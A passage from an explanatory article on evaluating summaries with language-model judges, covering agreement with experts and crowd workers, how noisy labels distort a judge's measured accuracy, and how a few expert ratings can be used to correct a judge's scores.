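| Experts with one another | Fluency | 0.59 |
| Experts with one another | Relevance | 0.40 |
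| Crowd workers with one another | All four qualities | 0.48 to 0.51 |
| Experts with crowd workers | Relevance, the highest of the four | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 with experts | Factual consistency | 0.73 |

The expert figures probably come from the second round of rating, when the experts could see one another's scores. Even so, the crowd workers agreed with one another about relevance more than the experts did.

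Qwen 3 agreed with the experts on factual consistency almost as much as the experts agreed with one another, without seeing their scores. *Rating Roulette* points out that the model's agreement with the experts, 0.73, is still below 0.8, the usual threshold for good agreement. By that standard, one expert could hardly replace another on factual consistency either, and certainly not on relevance. The models agreed less with the experts on the other qualities, and agreement on fluency was sometimes negative.

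The crowd workers' ratings differed from those of both the experts and the models. A researcher who had only the crowd's scores might therefore have rejected Qwen 3 as a judge of factual consistency. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' data, GPT-4 matched the experts far better than the selected crowd workers did.

There are two reasons to be careful with the *SummEval* result. The expert scores have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The summaries also come from systems built by 2020, so a model could judge them well and still favour its own summaries when comparing them with a person's. Dai and colleagues cite two studies in which model judges preferred their own outputs or those of similar models. They also cite evidence that using one text-generating model to evaluate another produces a bias against better outputs, including human-written ones.

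*Rating Roulette* tested three models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest was the most accurate and consistent on SummaC. More recent models may well do better, but their agreement with experts needs testing on recent summaries, where errors are rarer and harder to spot.

Model judges have also outperformed individual crowd workers outside summarisation. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether AI assistants support their users' control over their own decisions, for example by correcting misinformation or asking for missing details. A panel of 468 Prolific workers rated 900 replies, with about five ratings per reply. OpenAI's model o3 agreed more closely with the workers' average score (alpha of 0.58) than single workers did with the average of the others (alpha of 0.32).

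This doesn't show that o3 was right, because averaging removes much of the workers' random error, so a consistent judge that shares their general view will match the average better than most individual workers do. Sturgeon and colleagues say that crowd workers are not a source of truth on this task, and they tended to side with o3 when they examined cases where it and the workers disagreed.

Four model judges, including o3, agreed with one another (alphas from 0.72 to 0.80) more closely than o3 agreed with human raters. The models may have followed the written scoring rules more exactly than the human raters did, or they may have had the same faults.

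### Testing a judge against weak labels

Researchers usually evaluate model judges as they do other automatic metrics, by comparing their ratings with those of human raters, who are often crowd workers. If the human ratings are poor, even a good model judge will score badly in this comparison.

Suppose a judge chooses the better of two summaries 90% of the time, and a researcher tests it against labels that are right 75% of the time. If the two make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

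0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70

Measured against these labels, the judge appears to be right 70% of the time, a kappa of only 0.40 if each of the two summaries is the better one equally often. But even a perfect judge would agree with the labels just 75% of the time. The labels also halve the differences between judges. A judge that is right 80% of the time would score 65%, only 5 points below one that is right 90% of the time.

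A researcher who knows how accurate the labels are can correct for this. If the labels are right with probability q, and A is the observed agreement, the judge's accuracy is

(A − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1) = (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.90

But researchers rarely know q, which they could learn only by checking the labels against a more reliable source. The formula also fails if the judge and the labellers make the same mistakes.

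A model judge that shares human labellers' mistakes can look better than a more accurate judge when both are scored by agreement with the labels. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of summaries, the more accurate summary reads more smoothly in 80 pairs and less smoothly in 20. Labellers choose the smoother summary 90% of the time in both kinds of pair, so they are right in 72 of the 80 and 2 of the 20, or 74% overall. One judge always picks the smoother summary, so it is right in 80 pairs and agrees with the labels in 90. Another picks the more accurate summary 90% of the time in both kinds of pair, so it is right in 90 pairs but agrees with the labels in only about 69, if its mistakes within each kind of pair are independent of the labellers'.

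| Judge | Actually right | Agrees with one labeller | Agrees with a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the smoother summary | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| Picks the more accurate summary 90% of the time | 90% | 69% | 74% |

The researcher would choose the first judge, and collecting more labels would only make that choice seem safer. The same could happen if some labellers had copied their answers from a language model, because a judge based on a similar model would agree with them for the wrong reason.

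Studies of GPT-3 show how hard it is to tell whether people or metrics are wrong when they disagree. According to Dai and colleagues, Goyal and others concluded in 2022 that existing metrics couldn't reliably evaluate GPT-3's summaries, because people preferred those summaries while the metrics scored them much lower than other systems' summaries. This conclusion assumes that the people were right. But the crowd workers in *Revisiting the Gold Standard* preferred GPT-3's summaries even without seeing the article, so they can't have been judging only how well the summaries covered it. The metrics may also have been wrong, since many of them compared summaries with poor references.

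Some early studies tested a metric without ratings by checking whether it could distinguish human-written summaries from machine-generated ones. This method is valid only if the human-written summaries are better, which is doubtful for many news highlights.

Examining the cases where judge and labellers disagree, as Sturgeon and colleagues did, is a quick way to find out which side is wrong. Peisakhovsky and colleagues found many mislabelled summaries in a similar way. But this method misses any error that both sides make. In the example above, it would miss the 18 of 100 pairs where a single labeller and the judge that prefers smooth summaries agree on the wrong answer. Researchers would find some of these shared errors by deliberately adding errors to some summaries and by carefully checking a random sample of agreed cases against the source.

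### Correcting a judge with expert ratings

A researcher who can afford only a few expert ratings can use them to correct a model judge's scores. Dai and colleagues call this kind of combination promising but controversial. Suppose a judge gives 10,000 summaries by one system an average score of 4.3 out of 5. Experts then score 100 of these summaries, chosen at random. The experts' average for the 100 is 3.8 and the judge's is 4.2, so the judge scores them 0.4 higher than the experts do. The corrected average for all 10,000 is 4.3 − 0.4 = 3.9.

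Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 differences between the experts' scores and the judge's. If both sets of scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of ρ, the variance of these differences is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of the experts' scores. The value of the judge therefore depends heavily on ρ:

| Correlation between judge and experts | Expert ratings needed for the same precision without the judge |
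|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 |
| 0.75 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 67 |

If the judge's ratings correlate with the experts' at 0.9, the judge makes 100 expert ratings as informative as 500. At 0.5 it adds nothing, and below that this simple correction makes the estimate less precise than the experts' average alone. The researcher also has to repeat the correction for each system, because a judge that favours its own writing will be too generous to some systems and not to others. The correction only adjusts the average to match the judgement of whoever supplied the 100 ratings. If they were crowd workers who overrate smooth prose, the corrected average would also be too high for smooth prose.
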